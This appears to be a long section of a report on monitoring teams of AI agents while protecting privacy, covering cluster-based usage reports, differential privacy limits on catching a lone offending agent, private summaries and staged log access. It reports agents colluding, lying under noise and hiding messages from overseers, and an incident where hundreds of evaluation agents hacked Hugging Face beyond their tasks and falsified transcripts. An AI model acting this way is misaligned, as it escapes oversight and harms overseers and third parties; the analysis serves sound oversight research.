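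Honest mistakes are hard to find too, because nobody can compare the clusters with the conversations. Some questions that worked on WildChat, which has more casual and creative chats, produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. The instructions for naming clusters also favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so a cluster of conversations in which Claude merely agreed with the user may be labelled "uncritical sycophancy". In its guidance to the partners, Anthropic warns that cluster sizes cannot show how common a harm is, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It adds that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to questions about topics, not to judgments about behaviour. It recommends fixed categories for measuring how often something happens. Questions about problems should include "nothing to report" as a possible answer.

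### How well the summaries hide people

In the 2024 privacy test, a model rated 5,000 conversations at three stages on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 1 and 2 counting as private. About 10 per cent of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5 per cent of the summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or lower. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the rating model was correct about 98 per cent of the time. But the researchers had created the private examples by adding fictional details to harmless descriptions, and real leaks may be harder to recognise.

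For the 2026 pilot, a security lab at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters and failed, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in response.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who could add conversations to the sample. They used their own copy of Clio and fictional medical chats. When the attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, the attack on Claude models revealed the patient's disease in 39 per cent of cases, while guessing from those facts alone was right in 22 per cent. With the most vulnerable of the other models, the attacker could be almost certain of the disease in 65 per cent of cases.

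These tests favoured the attacker, because the samples had only about 1,000 chats and the final privacy check was off, though the researchers tested that check separately and found it unreliable. With 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms could be certain in only 2 per cent of cases with Claude models. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical, since an outsider would not know when conversations were being collected for a study or what question the study was meant to answer. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people close to them, might know. An overseer's own staff might also know.

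Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee, which Tamkin and colleagues say would be difficult to give for detailed written descriptions. Google's *Urania* (2025) does offer one. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to summarise 2.1 million conversations.

### A thousand agents on one account

The Clio paper does not give the minimum cluster size. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an Anthropic video that describes a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. Suppose a report uses lower minimums and includes a cluster only if it has at least 200 conversations from at least 50 accounts. The table shows what would happen to four patterns in a sample.

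| Pattern | Conversations | Accounts | Enough conversations? | Enough accounts? | In the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants at 60 clinics misread the same insurance form | 300 | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| A hospital group's 1,000 agents copy medical records to an outside tool | 1,000 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| A patient asks repeatedly about a rare disease | 250 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Assistants B and C secretly favour each other | 2 | 2 | no | no | no |

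If only conversations counted, the company's thousand misbehaving agents would form one of the most noticeable clusters in the report. Because a cluster also needs a minimum number of accounts to appear, and the agents count as one account, they are left out. Removing that minimum would include them, but it would also expose the patient, who has a single account too.

For people who use Claude themselves, the choice usually matters less. In a June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic counted about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, or 1.7 sessions each. But a company's agents can produce thousands of conversations from one account. If the more than 700 agents involved in the Hugging Face hack had all shared an account, a report with this rule would have left them out, however many messages they exchanged.

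An overseer could ask for each agent to be counted separately, but a cluster containing only one hospital group's agents might identify the group. Clio treats information that identifies an organisation as private. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic merged some small clusters with others. If this cluster were merged, the thousand agents might appear under "Manage healthcare records", with nothing to show that they were copying the records to an outside tool.

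Sampling can hide a pattern even before the minimum applies. If a company handles 25 million conversations and a study samples 250,000 of them, it will include about 10 of the 1,000 conversations in which agents copied records. The sample would contain 200 only if agents copied records in about 20,000 conversations. Switching off the minimum sizes, as Anthropic does for safety work, does not solve this problem.

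### What an overseer can learn about a team of agents

Group reports are better suited to finding problems that no one wrote a rule for than to answering the overseer's other four questions. Anthropic used Clio this way in October 2024, after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because its staff knew they could not predict every misuse. But a problem has to occur often enough to form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and cannot prove that something isn't happening.

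Whether a report reveals collusion depends on how the agents collude. Clustering groups similar conversations, which worked for the spam network because its accounts were all doing the same thing. Members of a small coalition often do different things. B might invent a reason to move a meeting while C claims to be busy, and their conversations could end up in separate clusters, each among hundreds of honest ones. Treating the team's whole run as one conversation would keep B and C together, but a one- or two-sentence summary of everything the team did might omit their scheme.

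A report can estimate how often agents break a stated rule if the model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation. As with the sealed monitor, false alarms may far outnumber the real cases when violations are rare. The total would then be useless as an estimate, but the overseer could still take a sudden rise as a warning that something had changed.

Readers cannot tell from the report whether the log is true, because the model summarises whatever the log contains. The model also removes details, such as times and names, that might have helped them notice a contradiction.

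The overseer also can't tell which agent was responsible, because the system deliberately removes identifying details. Someone with access to the records has to trace the cluster back to particular accounts and read their conversations, as Anthropic's staff did with the spam network.

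## Added noise and the detection of a single agent

Removing names and dropping small clusters hides most people from a report's readers, but nobody can prove how well it works. Differential privacy provides a provable guarantee by adding random noise to whatever the monitor publishes, so that no single record changes the result much. The guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote every other conversation in the sample, as Annamalai and colleagues' attacker tried to do on a smaller scale. But a misbehaving agent may also be a single record, so the noise could hide it from the overseer.

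### What the guarantee promises

Take two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A program $M$ that publishes a partly random result is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

The privacy budget is $\varepsilon$. Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, call $e^{\varepsilon}$ the risk multiplier because it limits how much one person's data can multiply the chance of any bad outcome. The factor is at most 1.1 for a budget of 0.1, 2.7 for a budget of 1, and about 22,000 for a budget of 10. The term $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, which many methods set to zero.

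The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density

$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2} e^{-\varepsilon |z|}.$$

One record can change a count by at most 1, and shifting the noise's probability curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise changes the count by less than 1 about 63 per cent of the time and by more than 3 about 5 per cent of the time. If 12 agents broke a rule, the monitor might publish 11.4 or 13.9. The guarantee holds even if the overseer knows exactly how the monitor draws the noise, and no later calculation on the published number can weaken it.

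Whether the overseer can detect a single agent depends heavily on what counts as one record, which could be a message, all the data about one user, or an agent's whole trace. Suppose an agent sends 200 messages that each contain private medical data. If the monitor protects single messages with $\varepsilon = 1$, the count of offending messages goes up by 200 and the overseer notices immediately. If the monitor protects whole agents, it can publish only a noisy count of offending agents, which goes up by 1.

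Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee because their $\varepsilon$ values add. If the same agent appears in ten reports, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, the total is 10. Kearns and colleagues also quote a tighter bound, under which the total grows only with the square root of the number of reports, but $\delta$ is slightly larger. If that extra $\delta$ is one in a million, the tighter bound is smaller than the simple sum only after about 110 reports.

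### Why a lone offender stays hidden

Let $D'$ be the team's record if assistant B behaves properly, and $D$ the record if B breaks a rule. The overseer reads the monitor's report and raises an alarm for some set $S$ of results. The probability of an alarm when B has behaved is the false-alarm rate, $a$. If the guarantee protects B's whole record, the definition gives

$$\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{B broke the rule}] \le e^{\varepsilon} a + \delta.$$

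No test can avoid this trade-off between the two kinds of error, because the definition covers every possible $S$. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) presents the trade-off as another way to define differential privacy. Statisticians normally picture a snooper trying to learn whether a particular person's data are in a dataset. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that any test the snooper tries must have either many false positives or many false negatives. The same limit applies to an overseer looking for one bad agent.

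Suppose the monitor publishes a noisy count of rule-breaking agents with $\varepsilon = 1$, and the overseer accepts a false alarm in 1 per cent of reports. The noise exceeds $t$ with probability $\frac{1}{2}e^{-t}$, which is 0.01 when $t = \ln 50 \approx 3.91$. The overseer should therefore raise an alarm when the published count is at least 3.91 above the count expected in normal times.

| Offenders above the expected count | Chance of an alarm |
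|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 99.9% |

The overseer catches a lone offender 2.7 per cent of the time, which is exactly the limit of $e \times 1\%$. It is almost certain to detect ten offenders, whether the team has twenty agents or twenty thousand. This assumes that the overseer knows the expected count. Honest agents also make mistakes, and if the number of mistakes varies from week to week, small groups of offenders are harder to detect.

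The overseer can detect a single offending agent more often by using a larger privacy budget for the count. The false-alarm rate in this table is still 1 per cent.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Alarm threshold above the expected count | Lone offender caught | Risk multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.1 | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 2.7% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 20% | 20 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 83% | 148 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 99.9% | 22,000 |

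Ten weekly reports with $\varepsilon = 1$ also use up a budget of 10. If the same agent breaks the rule every week, averaging the ten reports catches it a little over 40 per cent of the time. A single report that uses the whole budget catches it more often, but weekly reports give the overseer a figure every week. In both cases, detection improves only because the agent's record loses nearly all its protection.

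The overseer can also start from a detection rate and derive the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ from it, as *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) does for statistics about businesses. Catching a lone offender 90 per cent of the time with a 1 per cent false alarm rate requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5$, whatever the method. A count with Laplace noise requires 5.5. If the overseer wants that performance from each of several reports, each report needs its own $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.5.

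### When nobody may see the exact count

So far the monitor has counted the offenders exactly and then added noise once. If the agents' owners don't trust any monitor with the exact flags, each agent's wrapper can add noise before it reports. *Locally Private Parametric Methods for Change-Point Detection* (2026) considers this stricter arrangement for hospitals that share admission records with a city health office trying to spot an outbreak.

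For a yes-or-no flag, the wrapper reports the true value with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and the opposite value otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it reports the true value 73 per cent of the time. *Learning Unknown Interdependencies for Decentralized Root Cause Analysis in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) randomises anomaly flags in this way while tracing faults through a system whose data stays private to each part.

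The added noise makes detection much harder in a large team. Among 1,000 agents, about 270 flags will be wrong. The overseer can correct for the average error, but the estimated number of offenders still has a standard deviation of about 30. With a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the alarm threshold rises from 3.91 to about 71, and ten offenders set off the alarm only about 2 per cent of the time. Secret sharing could avoid most of this loss of accuracy, because the computers holding the shares could add noise just once, to the total, before revealing it.

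### Protecting patients without protecting agents

One objection is that an agent has no right to privacy about its own misconduct. The patients whose data it handles do have a right to privacy, so the monitor should treat each patient as one record and leave the agents without privacy protection.

This works well when each agent handles many patients. Suppose a hospital group runs 1,000 agents and each patient deals with only one of them. For each agent, the monitor publishes a noisy count of the patients whose records it copied to an outside tool. A patient can affect only one of these counts, so all 1,000 together use a budget of 1. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 1 per cent, the overseer must raise the threshold to 10.8. If an agent copied 20 patients' records, its count will still exceed the threshold more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the overseer will know which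 agent it was, but an agent that copied one record will almost certainly go undetected.

If patients deal with several agents, each patient can affect several counts, and the privacy losses add up again. A patient whose data pass through five agents uses a privacy budget of 5.

The separation does not hold for a personal assistant. B serves one user, so protecting everything about that user means protecting nearly everything B does. In the earlier example, B kept moving a meeting because its user might have gone into hospital. Reporting this unusual behaviour would also reveal information about the user's week.

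The monitor can report an agent's action without noise if the agent would have done the same thing had the user's private data been different. For example, if B posts on a message board that its operator never approved, and would have done so whatever was in the calendar, reporting the post reveals nothing about the calendar. A leaked diagnosis does depend on private data, because without the diagnosis there would have been nothing to leak, so either the monitor has to add noise or the patient has to accept that the overseer will learn something.

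### Watching for a change over time

Misconduct that continues for a long time is easier to detect if the privacy guarantee covers single observations rather than the agent's whole history. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams with Differential Privacy*, monitor several data streams for a change that affects some of them at the same time.

Their method keeps a running score for each stream. Suppose a healthy agent contacts an outside tool in 10 per cent of rounds, and a compromised one in 50 per cent. Each round with a contact adds $\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61$ to the agent's score. Each round without one subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$, but the score never falls below zero. A healthy agent's score keeps returning to zero, while a compromised agent's score grows by about 0.51 per round on average. Each round, the monitor sums the scores, adds fresh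 Laplace noise, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold that also contains noise.

The evidence against a compromised agent keeps growing while the noise stays about the same size, so even a lone offender can't escape detection indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the delay before an alarm is accurate when false alarms are very rare. In this example, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and one false alarm every 10,000 rounds, its main term gives roughly 80 rounds for one compromised agent, compared with 18 if the monitor adds no noise, and roughly 8 rounds for ten compromised agents. The privacy guarantee is 80 times weaker for the agent's whole conduct over those 80 rounds than for a single observation.

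Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on network traffic from nine household devices, including doorbells, thermostats and security cameras, which attackers had turned into a botnet. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the monitor raised an alarm soon after the attack began. They show only one run, and they had used earlier attacks of the same kind to work out what the traffic would look like. A new kind of misconduct would be harder to score. The alarm also doesn't identify the affected devices, a problem Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

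### Searching outwards from a known offender

Kearns and colleagues, who had terrorism and epidemics in mind, propose protecting the privacy of everyone except the targets of a search. In *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search*, the 2016 journal version of their preprint, an authority holds a network that shows who is in contact with whom. Some of the people in it are targets and the rest are protected. The authority can find out which group a person belongs to only by investigating them, and it doesn't have the resources to investigate everyone.

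Acting against the targets can expose the people who connect them. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of someone with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to an uncle who specialises in it and to a small-town doctor. If the police arrest both for insurance fraud connected with the disease, the neighbours may wonder how the two knew each other and guess who the patient is.

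The algorithm starts with one known target and works like this:

1. It investigates the contacts of known targets, starting with those who have the closest ties, until all the remaining contacts turn out to be innocent.
2. It gives everyone not yet investigated a score for closeness to the targets found so far, such as the number of contacts they share.
3. It adds Laplace noise to each score and investigates people in order of their noisy scores until it finds a new target.
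4. It returns to the first step with the new target, and stops when it has found $k$ separate groups.

The authority publishes only the confirmed targets. The first step needs no noise because it always ends with the whole connected group of targets, whatever contacts the innocent people have. The jump to a new group may go through an innocent person, like the patient in the example, so the algorithm adds noise there. The total privacy loss is $(k-1)\varepsilon$, which depends on the number of groups and not on how many people the authority investigates or catches.

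The guarantee uses the same inequality as ordinary differential privacy, but the two datasets being compared may differ only in the contacts of one protected person. Readers of the list therefore learn little about any protected person's contacts. The guarantee doesn't hide who is a target or which targets know each other, so the limit on catching a lone offender no longer applies.

Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked by the films they had appeared in together, with computer-generated targets. They used a budget of 0.05 for each new group. When most of the targets belonged to one large group, the algorithm found almost as many as a search without noise, and the risk multiplier levelled off at about 1.17. The gap between the two searches was wider when the targets formed several medium-sized groups. When all the groups were small, both searches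 found few targets. The risk multiplier stayed below 2 throughout.

An overseer who had already caught one agent could use the same method to look for its accomplices. Two agents would be linked in the network if they had exchanged messages, and investigating an agent would mean reading its trace. But the privacy guarantee covers only what the published list reveals. Investigators would still read the traces of innocent agents, a loss of privacy that Kearns and colleagues call intrusion. They point out that an authority could investigate everybody and achieve a perfect $\varepsilon$ of 0, because the list would not depend on anyone's contacts.

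The model also assumes that investigations are secret and never wrong, and that whether someone is a target is fixed and separate from the private data. With agents, the misconduct is often in the private messages themselves. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee is possible in that case. Their algorithm also needs a first offender to start from, and the noisy count was a poor way to find one.

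### Private summaries of conversations

Noise can protect written reports as well as counts. In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google built a differentially private counterpart to Clio. The difficulty is that a language model may repeat anything it reads, so they never let the model that writes the summaries see a conversation:

1. A program groups similar conversations into clusters, as in Clio, but adds noise when it picks the clusters' centres.
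2. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the clusters that seem too small.
3. A language model reads a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.
5. A language model writes a summary from those keywords alone.

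Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public collection of chats and compared its topics with those found by a similar system without privacy guarantees, to see how many of those topics Urania also covered. Each total privacy budget below is the sum of the budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and choosing the keyword list.

| Their name for the setting | Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics covered |
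|---|---|---|
| No privacy | no limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high privacy" setting allows a risk multiplier of 148, and it loses more than 90 per cent of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Language models that compared pairs of summaries preferred the private ones 62 to 70 per cent of the time, perhaps because those summaries were more concise. But when a model graded the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The missing topics should matter more to an overseer than the style of the summaries.

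The first topics lost may be the ones an overseer most needs. Between the two weakest settings, the number of summaries fell by 11 per cent, while topic coverage fell by 36 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out certain types of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. Relying on keywords also limits what an overseer can detect. A summary based on "medical", "records" and "upload" would not show whether the agent had permission to upload the records, and a new kind of misconduct may have no keyword.

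*SHIP* (2026), a later system for private summaries, uses a version of Urania as a baseline. That version reports each attribute separately, so an overseer might learn roughly how many agents handled medical records and how many used a certain outside tool, but would have to guess how many did both.

Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so it is much weaker for a user with fifty of them. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. This gap partly helps an overseer, because an agent that misbehaves in a thousand conversations can still form a visible cluster. Differential privacy limits how much one conversation can change the probability of a summary, but it doesn't restrict the words in that summary. Tucker-Ray and colleagues, who used Urania to study how people make images with AI, therefore go further than differential privacy guarantees when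 they write that Urania's summaries will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do.

### Scheduling with noisy messages

The agents can also add noise to their own messages while they work. Damle, Triastcyn and colleagues (2024) did this for SD-Gibbs, a constraint algorithm in which agents repeatedly pick values at random, favouring those that suit them and their neighbours. The agents report how much each change has gained or lost, and the agent at the top of the tree decides whether to keep the new solution. The picks leak preferences, since an agent that keeps picking slot 1 probably likes it, and the reported gains reveal valuations, as cost messages do.

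Their private version, P-Gibbs, makes three changes. It evens out the probabilities, so an agent that would have chosen among three slots with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 might use 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. It caps the reported gains and adds noise to them. It also lets only a random 10 or 20 per cent of the agents pick again in each round, which slows the build-up of privacy loss. The privacy guarantee covers an agent's entire set of preferences and holds even if all the other agents pool what they have seen. Unlike the encrypted algorithms, P-Gibbs also limits what the final schedule reveals, and it runs about as fast as the original.

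Damle and colleagues compared P-Gibbs with SD-Gibbs on 20 random problems of each of three types, with 50 rounds per run and $\delta = 0.01$. A quality of 1 means that P-Gibbs did as well as SD-Gibbs. With budgets below 1, average quality reached more than 0.92 for scheduling meetings, stayed above 0.8 for graph colouring and reached just over 0.75 for a physics problem. Raising the budget to 9.55 improved all three.

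The scheduling result is less impressive than it looks, because in one test the agents picked slots completely at random, with a budget of 0.32, and the quality was similar to that with a budget of 9.55. The test problems probably had so many good schedules that keeping the best of 50 random ones was nearly enough. A $\delta$ of 0.01 is also loose, since it would permit a method that revealed everything in one run out of a hundred.

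P-Gibbs is not suited to rules that a schedule must never break, because an agent that never picks a slot reveals that the slot is impossible. In the running example, the designers would have to turn the rules against double-booking and mismatched meetings into large but finite penalties, and accept that the agents might sometimes break those rules.

The noise also protects an agent that lies about its preferences. In one setting that Damle and colleagues tested, $\varepsilon$ was 0.662. Suppose an overseer reads all of C's messages, knows both C's true valuations and the false ones it might be using, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The overseer would detect the lie at most $e^{0.662} \times 1\% + 1\% \approx 2.9\%$ of the time. C could also skip the random draw, report whatever gains suited it and blame the noise. To prevent that, the wrapper would have to draw the noise itself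 and keep C from changing it.

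## Opening the records after an alarm

An overseer can learn from a flag, a signed verdict or a noisy count that something may be wrong, but finding out what happened usually means reading the agents' messages. Under staged access, the overseer sees very little while the agents run normally and opens more of the trace only for stated reasons. Most people's data then stays unread, but someone has to keep the full trace in case the overseer needs it.

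### From identifiers to full logs

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent, unlike a human employee, can automatically record everything it does. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using this ability. An agent identifier shows that an agent is taking part in an interaction. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, so that somebody can step in. Activity logs keep a record for later investigation. Each can be more or less intrusive.

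| Measure | Less intrusive | More intrusive |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A mark that some AI agent was involved | A unique identity, with a card that names the user, the agent's goals and its tools |
| Real-time monitoring | Checks on one agent against clear rules | Checks that combine the activity of many agents |
| Activity log | Summaries or samples | Every input and output |

Monitoring does not require a log. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring without one to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without keeping anyone's chat history. In 2024, some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging, as long as the company could check for abuse in real time, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. Without a log, a monitor can catch only the problems it can detect at the time.

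Where a log exists, Chan and colleagues suggest varying both how much detail people see and how many records they can open. People might see only statistics, records with identities removed, or records that identify people. An investigator might get every record, only those that match an approved search, or only specific records it has a compelling reason to see. In the earlier example of a hospital and an insurer whose agents negotiate over operations, a regulator could receive monthly totals. If a negotiation looked suspicious, the regulator could read it without the patient's name, and ask for the name only if it had to contact the patient.

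Chan and colleagues also warn that if agents do much of a person's work, records about the agents are nearly the same as records about the person. A government or the company that runs the agents could use these records for surveillance, so it matters who can open them.

### A log that nobody can open alone

The hospital and the insurer could combine existing techniques like this:

1. **Encrypt the messages.** The wrapper around each agent encrypts every message before storing it, using a new key for each negotiation. Only the case number, the time and the agents' identifiers stay readable.
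2. **Commit to the record.** The wrapper posts a fingerprint of each encrypted message to an append-only ledger, a shared list that people can add to but not edit. If someone later alters or removes a message, the fingerprints no longer match.
3. **Split the key.** The wrapper uses Shamir sharing to divide the key into five shares, any three of which can recover it. The hospital, the insurer, the regulator, a patients' association and a university get one each, and the wrapper deletes the key.
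4. **State the grounds.** After an alarm, the regulator names the case and explains what it needs to know. An independent adjudicator decides whether to approve the request and posts a commitment to the decision, with the date on which it will become public.
5. **Release one negotiation.** The holders check the decision and hand over their shares for that case only.
6. **Record who looked.** Each holder posts a notice that it has released a share. The regulator reads the messages on a machine that logs which ones it opens.

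The number of shares needed to open a record affects how easily the holders can open it secretly and how easily they can block its opening. If three of the five shares are needed, the hospital and the insurer cannot open a record by themselves or stop the other three holders from opening it. Requiring four shares would make secret openings harder, but the hospital and the insurer could then block any investigation of themselves by withholding their shares.

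In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a ledger of this kind for American courts, which often order technology companies to give customer data to the police. The courts keep many of these orders secret so that suspects don't find out, but sometimes forget to unseal them later. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest.

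In this design, a judge posts a commitment to every order, along with the date its secrecy ends. The police post a commitment to their data request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order, for example that both contain the same email address. The company does the same for the data it hands over. The public can check that each request matches an order without learning whose data the police wanted. Once the secrecy ends, anyone can ask the court to reveal the order.

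The courts can also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. Each judge splits a count, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into secret shares and distributes them among the servers of twelve regional appeals courts. The individual counts stay secret as long as at least one server remains uncompromised. Hospitals could use the same method to publish how often investigators had opened their logs.

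A ledger entry can itself reveal an investigation. In an area with little crime, a gang might change its behaviour if it learned that a local judge had approved surveillance. An agent that could read the ledger might likewise notice that its own case was being investigated. Frankle and colleagues' proofs can show that a request matches one of a group of recent orders without revealing which one, but the public then learns less about how the process works.

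The design doesn't force people to log honestly. If the police send a company a different request from the one they committed to, the company can report it. But if the two conspire and post nothing, the ledger has no record of the request, and Frankle and colleagues rely on a judge to ask for the paperwork when the evidence reaches court. Three holders of key shares could likewise meet in private and open the records of any negotiation they liked.

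### Warrants that open only matching messages

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, tried to make the encryption enforce the limits. In their first design, the police get a warrant from a judge and must post a public notice before they can use it. Rules fixed in advance determine what the notice must reveal and which warrants the system accepts, for example by capping the number of targets. From then on, each sender's software encrypts every message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can open their copy only if an active warrant covers that message, and otherwise the copy reveals nothing about the message's contents.

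With such a system, the regulator could get a warrant for next month's negotiations over knee operations and would be able to read only those. But it couldn't read the negotiation that set off the alarm, because the agents encrypted those messages before the warrant existed.

Opening past messages is much harder, because the sender has to encrypt each message so that a warrant nobody has written yet can open it. The simplest solution is a master key, but a thief who copied it could read everything without leaving a trace. Green and colleagues instead use the proof that a warrant has appeared on the ledger as the key. This requires extractable witness encryption, which probably cannot exist in a form that works for every kind of condition. They also prove that any system that meets their requirements for past messages would provide a form of this encryption. They suggest that systems for opening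 past messages may be inherently prone to abuse.

An overseer that waits for an alarm nearly always needs past messages, so splitting the key is a compromise. It works only if fewer than three of the five holders conspire. Two safeguards are available to the overseer but not to the police: it can require every agent to run inside a wrapper from the start, and the holders can delete their shares after a fixed time. Green and colleagues point out that criminals could encrypt their messages themselves before sending them. Agents could do the same, and the overseer would then be unable to read those messages even after opening the log.

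### Deciding when to open a record

The simplest rule is to open a record whenever the monitor raises an alarm, but this can expose many innocent people. In the earlier example of 1,000 negotiations, it would mean reading about 109 harmless records to find five of the ten improper disclosures.

A second monitor could check each flagged negotiation before anyone read it. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the regulator would open only about 12 harmless negotiations but find just three of the ten disclosures. Two language models are likely to misclassify the same passages, so the reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

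Staged access also cannot reveal disclosures that the monitor misses, because the regulator opens records only after an alarm. To look for them, the regulator could open some unflagged negotiations at random. In this example, about 886 negotiations raise no alarm, and five of them contain a disclosure. Opening 50 at random would give the regulator a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, it would have to open about 330.

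Random checks work much better when the problem is common. If agents leaked private data in 69 per cent of negotiations, as they did in AgentLeak's tests, more than half of the unflagged negotiations would contain a leak. Opening the records of five of them would almost certainly reveal at least one leak. A small random sample can therefore show that a monitor is failing badly, but it is unlikely to find a rare offence.

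The hospital has a reason to set the alarm threshold high, since each opened record might embarrass it. The regulator may set it too low, because patients, rather than the regulator, lose privacy when records are opened. A fully automatic trigger is risky too, because an agent trying to expose a rival's records could provoke an alarm. Patients should be able to ask for records to be opened themselves, although most would never learn that anything had gone wrong.

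### Earlier alerts at OpenAI

Before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI received alerts that could have led it to act sooner. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had been leaving each other messages on improvised boards since 12 May 2026. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Incident-response leaders did not yet understand that the agents' messages mattered.

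Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in and a day after a further alert.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used them mainly on its internal coding agents. Its report says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. That wording implies that no such monitor was running on these evaluations. The estimate is OpenAI's own, for a system it expanded after the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they failed to act on an alert.

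OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Similarly, an overseer could by default block anyone from deleting the records as soon as an alarm goes off, while still requiring approval to read them.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the records. Two members of METR's staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

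They could read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. OpenAI also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained over a hundred.

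The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators could have used this statement to warn readers without revealing the secret. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

The investigators also had to find out whether OpenAI had given them the right records. By the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. They took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

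It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. This time, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them, and six more to a likely author. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Any overseer with two separate records of the same events can run this test by checking just a small random sample from one against the other.

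With the fuller set, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. They reconstructed how the agents divided the work and showed that agents had joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They could not explain why a large group of agents stopped at once early on 12 July. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, whereas OpenAI says no attempt at falsification it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

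The agreed scope did not cover other questions an overseer would want answered, including how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had responded.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents read most of the material and pick out passages for them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack. The reading agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check thoroughly.

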